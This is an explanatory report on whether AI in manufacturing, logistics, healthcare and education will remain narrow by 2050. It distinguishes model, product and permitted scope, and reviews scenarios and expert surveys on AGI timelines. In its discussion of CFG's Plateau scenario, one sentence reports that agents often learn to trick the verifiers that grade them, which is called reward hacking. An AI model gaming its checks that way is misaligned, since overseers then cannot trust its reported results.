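# Will AI in Factories, Logistics, Clinics and Schools Still Be Narrow in 2050?

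## What would it mean for AI to be narrow in 2050?

Narrow artificial intelligence, also known as task-specific or weak AI, is software that does one task or a small fixed set of tasks and cannot take on a new one until somebody rebuilds or retrains it. Examples include a chess engine and a program that reads the amount on a cheque. Narrow AI is usually contrasted with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. For decades this distinction made little practical difference because, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) notes, every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow until very recently, and no serious researcher claimed otherwise.

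A common forecast is that by 2050 AI will be used throughout manufacturing, logistics, medical diagnosis and education, but each system will still do only its own job. One will spot defects on a production line, another will plan delivery routes, another will flag suspicious scans, and another will drill pupils in fractions. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the think tank CFG, describes a similar future without the 2050 date. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI "settles into useful but narrow applications without achieving general intelligence".

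That sentence contains a claim about applications and a claim about intelligence, and one could be true while the other is false. Suppose that in 2050 a hospital runs twelve AI products, each limited to a single job, and that all twelve are the same large model with different settings. "Narrow" could reasonably describe the products, the model's abilities or the uses its licence allows. The forecast would be right about the products but wrong about the model. If the licence forbids the software to do anything beyond those twelve jobs, a hospital lawyer might also call it narrow, whatever else the model can do.

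### How developers build single-task and general-purpose models

The ambiguity is fairly new, and it comes from a change in how developers make AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe the older method, supervised learning. Developers start from a task and collect examples of it, each pairing an input with the correct answer. For a chest X-ray tool, the inputs would be images and the answers radiologists' verdicts, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until its outputs reproduce the verdicts. The developers then measure its accuracy on examples they held back from training. The resulting model takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer. To make it look for fractures instead, they would usually build a new model from scratch. They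 could sometimes adapt the old one with a little new data (transfer learning), but Wang and colleagues say this is less common for such systems because rebuilding is simpler.

Developers begin training a general-purpose model without a particular task in mind. They gather a very large body of text, images or other data and give the model an exercise that needs no human labelling, such as filling in words hidden from a sentence. This is called "self-supervised" learning because the data supply the answers, which allows the exercise to run over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). To fill gaps in arbitrary text well, the model has to form an internal representation of how words relate to one another.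 It can then use that representation to translate, summarise, write code and do many other tasks for which nobody specifically trained it.

Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. The term overlaps heavily with "general-purpose model" but emphasizes the model's role as a base for other products. Neither term is precisely defined. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that data are "broad" if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks, which includes a large crawl of the web and excludes weather records, but it acknowledges that this is too vague for a legal definition.

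Adaptation can be as simple as typing an instruction, or it can mean fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a large collection of radiological images. Whoever fine-tunes the model need not know how it was made. Wang and colleagues hold that a general-purpose model fine-tuned to make a single kind of prediction is still general-purpose. In distillation, by contrast, developers train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". If they do so over a limited range of tasks, the student may well be narrow even though the teacher was not.

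### Model scope, product scope and permitted scope

The chest X-ray tool shows why breadth needs three measurements. A company might license a general image-and-text model that can describe a holiday photograph, read a bar chart, translate a leaflet and comment, with uneven quality, on most kinds of medical image. That range of tasks is the *model scope*.

The company fine-tunes the model on chest X-rays and builds it into a triage tool, which moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. Radiologists see a worklist with flags for a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung and pneumonia. The tool has no text box for questions, so nobody can ask it about the leaflet. Its *product scope* is three findings on one type of image.

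The company then applies for clearance. A regulator assesses a medical product for the use its maker declares (called "intended use" in the United States and "intended purpose" in the European Union). In this invented case, the company has declared, and gathered evidence for, only the collapsed lung, so the *permitted scope* is one finding. The software may be quite good at detecting fluid, but the company is not allowed to sell it for that. Hospital managers could impose the same limit by switching off every flag but one.

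The tool is narrow as a product and in what it is permitted to do, but the model it runs on is not. The EU's AI Act, as Wang and colleagues quote it, also treats such a model as general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and filters.

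The three scopes do not always shrink in that order. A voice assistant can bundle separate narrow programs for speech, alarms and music, and so offer more than any one of them. The scopes also change at different speeds. A regulator can clear the second finding without anyone altering the software, and a company can widen a product by adding a text box, but a single-task model needs new training before it can do another task. Forecasting narrow AI in 2050 because of technical limits is therefore different from forecasting it because regulators and buyers are expected to keep the limits in place.

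### Generality comes in degrees

Older forecasts mostly sorted AI into a few broad levels with nothing in between. *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017) used three levels, narrow, general and superintelligent, and defined narrow AI as systems that perform only one task. Its examples included Apple's assistant Siri, which already fit that definition poorly.

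*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates performance from generality, which the ladder had merged. Performance is graded from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) up to "superhuman". Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The chess engine Stockfish is superhuman and narrow. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, was general but only emerging, because it was competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics. The assessment of mathematics is now dated. Bengio and colleagues report that specialised reasoning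 systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025.

Two columns are still a coarse division, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third, "broad", for diverse and complex tasks across several domains. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality is a matter of degree and propose five levels, with a zero for systems that can do nothing.

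| Level | What the system can do | Where Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place real systems |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close neighbours | AlphaGo, the Go-playing program |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
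| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | The entire range of human cognitive tasks | None |

A chess engine belongs at G.1, by analogy with AlphaGo. So does a warehouse robot that only carries shelves along a marked floor. A warehouse robot that steers around people, picks up assorted goods and packs them does several related jobs, much as Waymo's car does, so it fits G.2. A chatbot of 2026 is at least at G.3. Whether the best chatbots have reached G.4 depends on how well a system must do a task for the task to count, and the five levels give little guidance on this. The natural boundary of narrow AI is between G.2 and G.3, since a system at G.2 still fits the phrase "a small fixed set of tasks" and a system at G.3 does not.

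People will still disagree about whether some systems are narrow. Morris and colleagues classify the image generator DALL-E 2 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as narrow. Bengio and colleagues list later versions of both as general-purpose. They say they include structure predictors because developers can adapt them to other problems, such as predicting how proteins interact. The two groups consider different versions, but they also use different rules. Morris and colleagues appear to classify a system by what it already does, and Bengio and colleagues by what it could become with some further work.

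### Are language models narrow?

Most regulators' texts and the International AI Safety Report treat large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, as the standard example of general-purpose AI. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, instead classes all existing AI as domain-specific, from Go programs to the GPT models, and dismisses "general purpose" as a misleading marketing term.

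Rehak's case rests partly on his definition of AGI, the only alternative to narrow AI that he recognises. AGI would have abstract thought, creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. With no category in between, all AI counts as narrow, and probably will for a long time, however many tasks a system can do.

His other argument, which deserves more weight, is that a language model returns some answer to every prompt, but the answer is often not useful, and it takes a lot of contextual knowledge to tell. This matters for the definition that Morris and colleagues give, which counts only tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, so a higher standard lowers the count. A model that looks general to a casual user may look much narrower to a radiologist. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe current capabilities as "jagged", with expert-level answers to science questions alongside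 failures at counting the objects in a picture.

Even on a lower count, language models can do more than one task. Rehak himself accepts that they could be useful for entertainment, artistic inspiration, programming assistance and mass-producing spam. One model can do all of these without retraining, so it is not narrow AI as defined here, regardless of how reliable it is.

### Why "no AGI by 2050" does not imply "narrow in 2050"

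A system at G.3 or G.4 falls short of the full human range but is far too broad to count as narrow. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT in their "emerging AGI" cell, which, despite its name, describes systems that are general in breadth but well below what most people mean by AGI. The 2017 ladder treated any machine that was not yet general as narrow. Many people still reason this way, so they can mistake an argument against AGI for an argument that AI will stay specialised.

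AGI has no settled meaning. In an interview for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris called it "often a very controversial concept". She and her colleagues reviewed nine definitions. OpenAI's requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Another comes from the AI researchers Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argued that the leading language models of 2023 were already AGI. Surveys of expert opinion use still other definitions. A forecaster can therefore move the predicted date of AGI by decades by changing the definition, even while expecting machines to have the same abilities.

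The inference also fails in the other direction, because AGI could exist in 2050 while clinics still bought triage tools that flag one finding. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not by whether anyone deploys it, partly because legal, ethical and social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use. They also don't require physical skill, so a machine could meet their definition and be unable to pack a box. This limits how much an AGI forecast can tell us about warehouses.

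### Three versions that could be judged in 2050

A forecast that anyone can score needs fixed terms, and existing frameworks supply only some of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to adjudicate claims about AGI, finds no established procedure for revising the levels of Morris and colleagues or the tests behind them, so a judge in 2050 could change the boundaries between levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Distinguishing G.2 from G.3 requires less of the tests, since a judge needs to find success in a few unlike domains, not all of them.

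The following choices are somewhat arbitrary. The forecast is judged on 31 December 2050, using a random sample of deployments from each of the four sectors. A deployment is one AI product in use at one organisation, so a general assistant used in a thousand schools counts a thousand times. The usual wording, "each system", would make the forecast false if there were a single counterexample, so here the forecast is true for a sector if more than half of its deployments are narrow.

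For model scope, the forecast is that more than half of deployments will run only on models at G.1 or G.2. An assessor would test each model outside its product on writing, calculation and image interpretation, giving it instructions or at most a thousand new examples per task. A model that matched the median skilled adult in at least two of the three areas would count as general-purpose. The stronger claim that no general-purpose models will exist is not worth testing because it is already false under the EU's definition.

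Judged by product scope, AI is still narrow in 2050 if *more than half of deployments offer a fixed list of tasks within one domain, and users cannot get anything else done by asking*. An assessor can check a product by reading its manual and using it for an afternoon. The chest X-ray tool would count as narrow by this definition but not by the previous one.

AI would be narrow in permitted scope if *more than half of deployments operate under a law, a regulator's clearance, a contract or an employer's rule that names the tasks the system may do and excludes the rest*. This is judged from the documents that set these limits, regardless of what the software could do. An assistant that a school lets its teachers use as they please would count against the forecast, even if they only used it to make worksheets.

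## Who has forecast widespread but specialised AI, and how have the forecasts held up?

The most detailed early forecast of widespread, specialised AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. In 2015 the project asked seventeen experts, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, how AI would change life in a typical North American city over the following fifteen years. The panel covered eight areas, including transport, home and service robots, healthcare and education. Manufacturing was not one of them, and the panel mentioned factories only in passing, so its record is more useful for logistics, clinics and schools.

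### Why the 2016 panel expected AI to stay specialised

The panel described the AI systems of the time as "highly tailored to particular tasks" and said that each application typically took years of specialised research and careful, custom construction. It expected large increases in the use of AI "in similarly targeted applications", such as self-driving cars, diagnostic tools and devices for elder care.

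The description was fair, since separate tutoring programs covered geography, electrical circuits, genetics and chemistry, and none of them could teach another's subject. Home robots were even more limited. The first Roomba vacuum cleaner had 512 bytes of working memory, and its most intelligent behaviour was avoiding falls down stairs. By 2016 there were sixteen million Roombas, and robot vacuums could map a whole house in three dimensions, but they still only cleaned floors.

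The panel gave much less argument for its second step, which was to infer what AI would be like from what it was like at the time. It held that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind, which implies that generality could increase along with the other three. The panel expected AI techniques to advance gradually, and this was the closest it came to giving a reason why generality would not increase much by 2030.

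### How its expectations stand in late 2026

The target year has not arrived, so any verdict is provisional. But the claim that matters most here, that each application needs its own years of research, has already proved wrong. Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation models" in 2021, five years after the panel reported. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI systems can now pass professional exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple instructions, and a single system can handle text, images, audio and video.

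Some of the work the panel had in mind remains, but it has changed. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model still has to connect it to patient records, check its security and train staff. This installation work can take years, but it doesn't make the model narrow. If products in 2050 are specialised, the reason will have to be something other than the difficulty of building each one from scratch.

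**Transport.** The panel expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon and cited a forecast of wide adoption by 2020. It even expected traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete. None of this happened on time. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drive most cars. The panel had noticed one possible cause of delay: nobody knew how much better than human drivers the cars would have to be before the public accepted them. The Government Office for Science cites a 2020 study by Liu, Wang and Vincent which found that people wanted them to be significantly safer than ordinary cars. Self-driving cars still only drive, so the forecast that AI would be specialised has held up better than the timetable.

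**Robots.** The panel was more cautious about robots, perhaps because home robots had already disappointed people. It expected special-purpose machines to deliver parcels, clean offices and guard buildings, but thought the cost of reliable hardware would limit them to "narrowly defined applications for the foreseeable future". That forecast has broadly held. The panel also thought that research on robot arms might reach homes around 2025, which now looks early. In one of the Government Office for Science's faster scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's job by 2029, yet robots that adapt to changing surroundings are still not widespread outside industry in 2030. The scenario is a forecast rather than evidence, but it suggests that the panel's reasoning about hardware still persuades people ten years later.

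**Healthcare.** Fully automated radiology would "probably not" arrive within fifteen years, the panel thought, but software would begin to sort urgent scans from routine ones and to give a second opinion. It had several reasons:

- The hard part is judging whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer, which is much harder than recognising a liver.
- Strict rules govern such judgements.
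- A radiologist would probably have to look at the image anyway, which reduced the value of the software.
- Healthcare regulations made it difficult for hospitals to pool their data.

So far the panel has been right about radiology. Radiologists still read scans, and companies sell them software for triage and second reading. The panel did not foresee that patients would take their symptoms to a general chatbot. The Government Office for Science says a growing number of people now do this, at the risk of getting inaccurate advice. The panel came fairly close when it saw an opportunity to build "true cognitive assistants" that could hold a free-form conversation, but it had doctors in mind as the users.

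**Education.** As the panel expected, computer tutors have spread without replacing teachers. The panel was less accurate about the kind of software, imagining adaptive courses, online lectures and virtual-reality visits to archaeological sites. Much of the growth has come from general chatbots, which can attempt geography, circuits and genetics, though this breadth doesn't show how well they teach. The panel blamed slow adoption in schools on a lack of money and a lack of solid evidence that pupils learned more. A free chatbot removes the obstacle of money but doesn't provide that evidence.

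**Techniques.** The panel expected researchers to return to some older methods as they reached the limits of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). This has mostly not happened, and the leading systems are still large neural networks. But the panel also allowed that small improvements in technique, computing power or data could occasionally produce "novel, game-changing applications". It deserves some credit for this, because it is a reasonable description of how language models developed.

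AI use at work is also still limited. The Government Office for Science, drawing on official figures, reports that about one British firm in four uses AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. It also cites data from the AI company Anthropic in which 99% of adoption is in computer-based tasks. Anthropic sells access to a general-purpose model, so its data presumably don't cover most warehouse robots and factory cameras.

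The forecasts that have held up best were based on three obstacles: expensive hardware, regulation and the need for professional judgement. The panel's forecast for cars was wrong because it underestimated obstacles like these. The claim that each application must be built separately was based on how engineers worked in 2016, and it held for about five years. These are only a few cases, judged early, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to be wary of any forecast for 2050 that depends mainly on the limits of today's methods.

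### What the Plateau scenario needs

More recent forecasters have had to explain why AI would stay limited when general-purpose models already exist. In its Plateau scenario, CFG (the Centre for Future Generations) does this with four assumptions:

- Developers use up the high-quality data on the internet, and artificial data prove a costly and ineffective substitute.
- AI agents, which act on a computer on the user's behalf, lose track during long jobs and do not generalise well from one kind of work to another.
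- Firms take years to build AI into complex processes.
- Investors, worried by geopolitical tension and slow returns, stop paying for ever-larger training facilities.

The scenario's assumption about agents bears most directly on narrowness. Developers train agents by trial and error, using a program called a verifier to grade each attempt. One verifier might check a piece of calculus, and another might confirm that the agent placed an online order correctly. The method works very well on tightly defined tasks. But every domain needs its own verifier, and agents often learn to trick the verifier instead of mastering the task (reward hacking). Progress therefore comes one domain at a time. This revives the 2016 panel's claim, with separate verifiers instead of separate models.

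Even so, the specialised products in CFG's Plateau scenario are built on broadly capable models. People run capable chatbots on their phones, and one family of models serves as coding assistant, research tool and companion. Accountants rely on financial agents to reconcile statements, while agents meant to handle any website or program get sidetracked and cost too much to run, because they must constantly take snapshots of the screen.

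CFG's scenario has progress flattening further by late 2026 while investment dries up. Neither had happened when the Government Office for Science published its scenarios in June 2026. The Office reported that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that outside funding for AI companies grew by over 200% in 2025. It also cited an estimate that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, succeeding roughly half the time. Although the Office cautions that this measure covers one kind of work at partial reliability, the plateau in CFG's scenario is at least late.

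A plateau that began in 2029 could support the forecast for 2050 just as well as one that began in 2026. It is harder to explain why the plateau would last. CFG wrote two endings to its Plateau scenario, and both depend on the result of a final, enormous training run. In one, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and investors cautiously return during 2028. In the other, the run succeeds, rivals soon catch up, and the plateau ends before 2028. Both endings stop in 2029, so neither gives a reason to expect the limits to hold for another two decades. CFG also chose its scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking, so including Plateau does not mean that CFG considers it likely.

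### Slow Burn is slow without being narrow

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, developed its five scenarios for 2030 with experts from government, universities and industry. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and security. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both get a 1 for capability.

Even a 1 means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers lack computing power, data on specialised work and better model designs. By 2030 AI nevertheless writes nearly all code, navigates well-known apps and websites, and performs about as well as a competent human assistant on clearly defined jobs. It automates many digital workflows as capably as people do. Skilled humans are still better at strategy, negotiation, building relationships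 and open-ended work. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels, such a system would be at G.3 or higher. *The slowest of the five scenarios is therefore not narrow in model scope, and neither are the others.*

This result partly reflects how the Government Office for Science designed the exercise. Its capability scale covers only the most capable general-purpose systems, so the exercise excluded any future without them. The Office considers specialised AI separately, when it discusses adoption. The choice of scale is still informative, because officials who wanted a range of plausible futures, including disappointing ones, did not think it worth including one in which the best AI is narrow.

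Slow Burn comes closer to the common forecast in how people use AI. In Slow Burn, organisations often give AI limited access and autonomy because they worry about legal liability, reliability and public acceptance. Public opposition deters some uses in healthcare and education, two of the four sectors this report covers. However, AI with little autonomy can still be allowed to do many kinds of task. For example, a teacher may have to check every answer an AI assistant gives but still be free to use it for a wide range of work.

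Slow Burn matches the common forecast most closely in factories. In Slow Burn, AI-guided robots work in controlled surroundings on specific, repetitive tasks that require precision but little adaptability. The common forecast describes much the same for 2050, but the Government Office for Science offers Slow Burn only as a picture of 2030.

The UK's health department later adapted the scenarios for its own planning. Its officials assumed high AI capability and used the three more advanced scenarios, leaving out Slow Burn. They focused on how the health service would deploy and govern advanced AI. They chose these scenarios as demanding tests of current policy, not as predictions. Still, the choice shows that planners in one of the four sectors thought their time was better spent preparing for capable general systems.

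The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely any of its AI scenarios is. It also leaves out new British government policies, so the scenarios cannot show what would happen if ministers restricted AI to approved tasks.

### Forecasts for 2040 and 2055

Slow Burn includes a short outlook to 2040 that describes two possibilities. If the obstacles to adoption persist, AI's economic legacy could be modest, like that of information technology in the 1990s. Alternatively, researchers could surprise institutions with a sudden breakthrough in model design. The Government Office for Science thinks a slowdown could make such a surprise more likely. The outlook does not describe AI becoming more specialised over the decade.

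Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked experts and analysts in autumn 2023 whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 who answered its questions on AGI, 49% considered this unlikely, 45% considered it likely and 6% did not know. AI can fall short of AGI without being narrow, so the 49% were not necessarily forecasting narrow AI. Some of them may have expected AGI but doubted that scientists would agree it had been achieved. The centre did not ask for written answers on AGI, so the respondents' reasons are unknown.

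Economic forecasts that do not assume AGI can also be misread as forecasts of narrow AI. According to *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), most optimistic growth forecasts from banks and consultancies do not assume AGI. They treat generative AI as a "general purpose" technology, comparable to the steam engine or the internet. Economists use this term for a technology with uses across the economy, so a large collection of narrow programs could qualify. The article's better evidence comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who argued that AI development could stop at the level of the leading models of spring 2025 and still bring a decade of major changes in medicine, law, education and coding. Those models could already handle many different kinds of task, so the future Mollick describes is not one of narrow AI.

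The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), which runs to 2055, is the only one of these forecasts that extends past 2050. One of the 22 trends in its summary is that societies and economies will become "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". This supports the common forecast that AI will be widespread but leaves open whether it will be specialised, because a society could depend on thousands of single-task programs or on a few general models. The main uncertainties about technology in the summary are whether computer chips will keep improving at the old rate, how far the physical and virtual worlds will blur, and how people and states will adapt. The ministry assumes that predicting the future is impossible, so it intends the trends as context for planning.

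None of these sources gives an argument that AI will still be specialised in 2050. The 2016 panel argued that AI would be specialised, but its forecast only ran to 2030, and the technical part of its argument has failed. CFG and the Government Office for Science give reasons why progress might slow in the late 2020s, but they start from models that are already general. Developers could keep building products with those models even if progress slowed. A forecaster who expects narrow AI in 2050 would have to explain why products built on general models would stay specialised.

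## What do experts and forecasters expect by 2050?

Most of the scenario writers declined to say how likely their futures were. Surveys and forecasting panels do give probabilities, but no major one has asked whether everyday AI will still be specialised in 2050. They ask when machines will match or surpass people at all or nearly all work. The implied chance of this by 2050 ranges from about 20% to well over half, depending on who answers and how the question is worded.

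### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is inherently an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

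AI Impacts asks a different, randomly chosen group a similar question about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
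| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The first two surveys covered researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the third, AI Impacts added four venues and offered each participant $50, after a pilot comparing response rates with and without payment. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that most respondents see only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations.

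Sources disagree about the 2022 survey's date for a 50% chance. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put it 36.6 years away, in 2059, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives 2060 for the same survey. Counting 36.6 years from mid-2022 leads to early 2059, so the original figure looks right. The difference matters little, but it is why some accounts report a fall of 13 years between 2022 and 2023 and others a fall of 12.

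AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered 21 months before publication, so they had not seen any of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026. The dates in the table come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

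### Why 2047 and 2116 can come from one survey

The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap between them has exceeded fifty years in every round of the survey.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The people asked about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This probably made them think of hard cases, so they may well have given later dates than they would have if asked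 about "every task" in the abstract.

Slow adoption should not explain the long delay, because AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility and not adoption. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

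Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year by which they think HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first format produced a 50% date of 2040 and the second a date of 2057, on either side of 2050.

The headline date depends on how the analyst combines the answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three pairs of year and probability that each respondent gives, averages the curves and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 data by combining the answers on tasks and occupations and using the median curve instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has only moderate confidence that the two questions should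 be combined, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

The 2023 survey implies that the chance of full automation by 2050 is a little over 50% based on the question about tasks, a little under 20% based on the question about occupations, or a little over 20% based on Adamczewski's combination of the two. These figures hide most of the disagreement among respondents. In the combined data, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

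### Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practised forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute also recruits "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters and subject experts together to debate long-term risks. In a follow-up with some of the participants, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 21%, and experts put it at about 45%.

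The institute now periodically surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026 it asked them how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 80%. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the institute's definition, AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

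Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anybody can submit forecasts, expect much earlier dates. In late July 2026 their median date was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first "general AI system" (about 1,900). Both questions depend on a single system passing a fixed set of tests, and the harder set includes a robotics task. Fixed tests are easier to judge than "every occupation", but a system can pass them and still be worse than people at a great deal of work.

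An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews suggests how much a looser definition can change the answer. It surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Under this definition, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, though just over half thought that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. These percentages are rough because there were so few respondents.

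### Turning the LEAP answers into a chance for 2050

The LEAP experts' median year of 2050 is easy to misread as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. It applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Half of the 80% falls in 2050 or earlier:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or about 40%.

This is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question need not be the expert with the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel had three members:

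| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the invented panelists' own chances for 2050 are 16%, 30% and 86%, with a median of 30%. Other invented panels would have a true median above 40%. The institute could find the real experts' median by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median. Until it does, the estimate can be no more precise than "somewhere around 40%".

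The definition has a larger effect on what the 40% means. Suppose that in 2050 one model outperforms nearly all lawyers, accountants, programmers and radiologists, but is still worse than the best tenth of diplomats. Under LEAP's definition, AGI would not have arrived, so this world would count toward the other 60%, as would a world in which AI has barely improved since 2026. The panel's answers do not show how the 60% divides between these two kinds of world, and that split matters most for forecasting whether AI will still be narrow.

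LEAP's definition, like that of Morris and colleagues, leaves out physical work, so the 40% figure is of little use for forecasting what happens in warehouses.

### Reasons to distrust the dates

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose 170 respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of them were among the hundred most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than other AI researchers do.

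AI Impacts avoids most of this problem by inviting everyone it can reach who published at the chosen venues. Its *FAQ* on methods argues that people underrate the surveys' robustness because of misunderstandings. In 2023, AI Impacts found that most groups responded at similar rates, although authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person it contacted. The response rate has fallen in every round. The leading AI companies also now publish less at these venues, so Portfolio reports that their researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, as their employers' leaders do, the survey's dates are somewhat too late.

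Expert forecasts can shift by more than a decade within a few years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016. The combined forecast of these repeat participants moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. AI Impacts' date moved 12 or 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

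Expectations about concrete tasks changed far less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good school history essay, in 2022 and 2023. On average the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This may be partly because tasks already expected within a decade have less room to move. Still, respondents who bring HLMI forward by more than a decade while barely changing their forecasts for the steps towards it may be reacting to the general mood.

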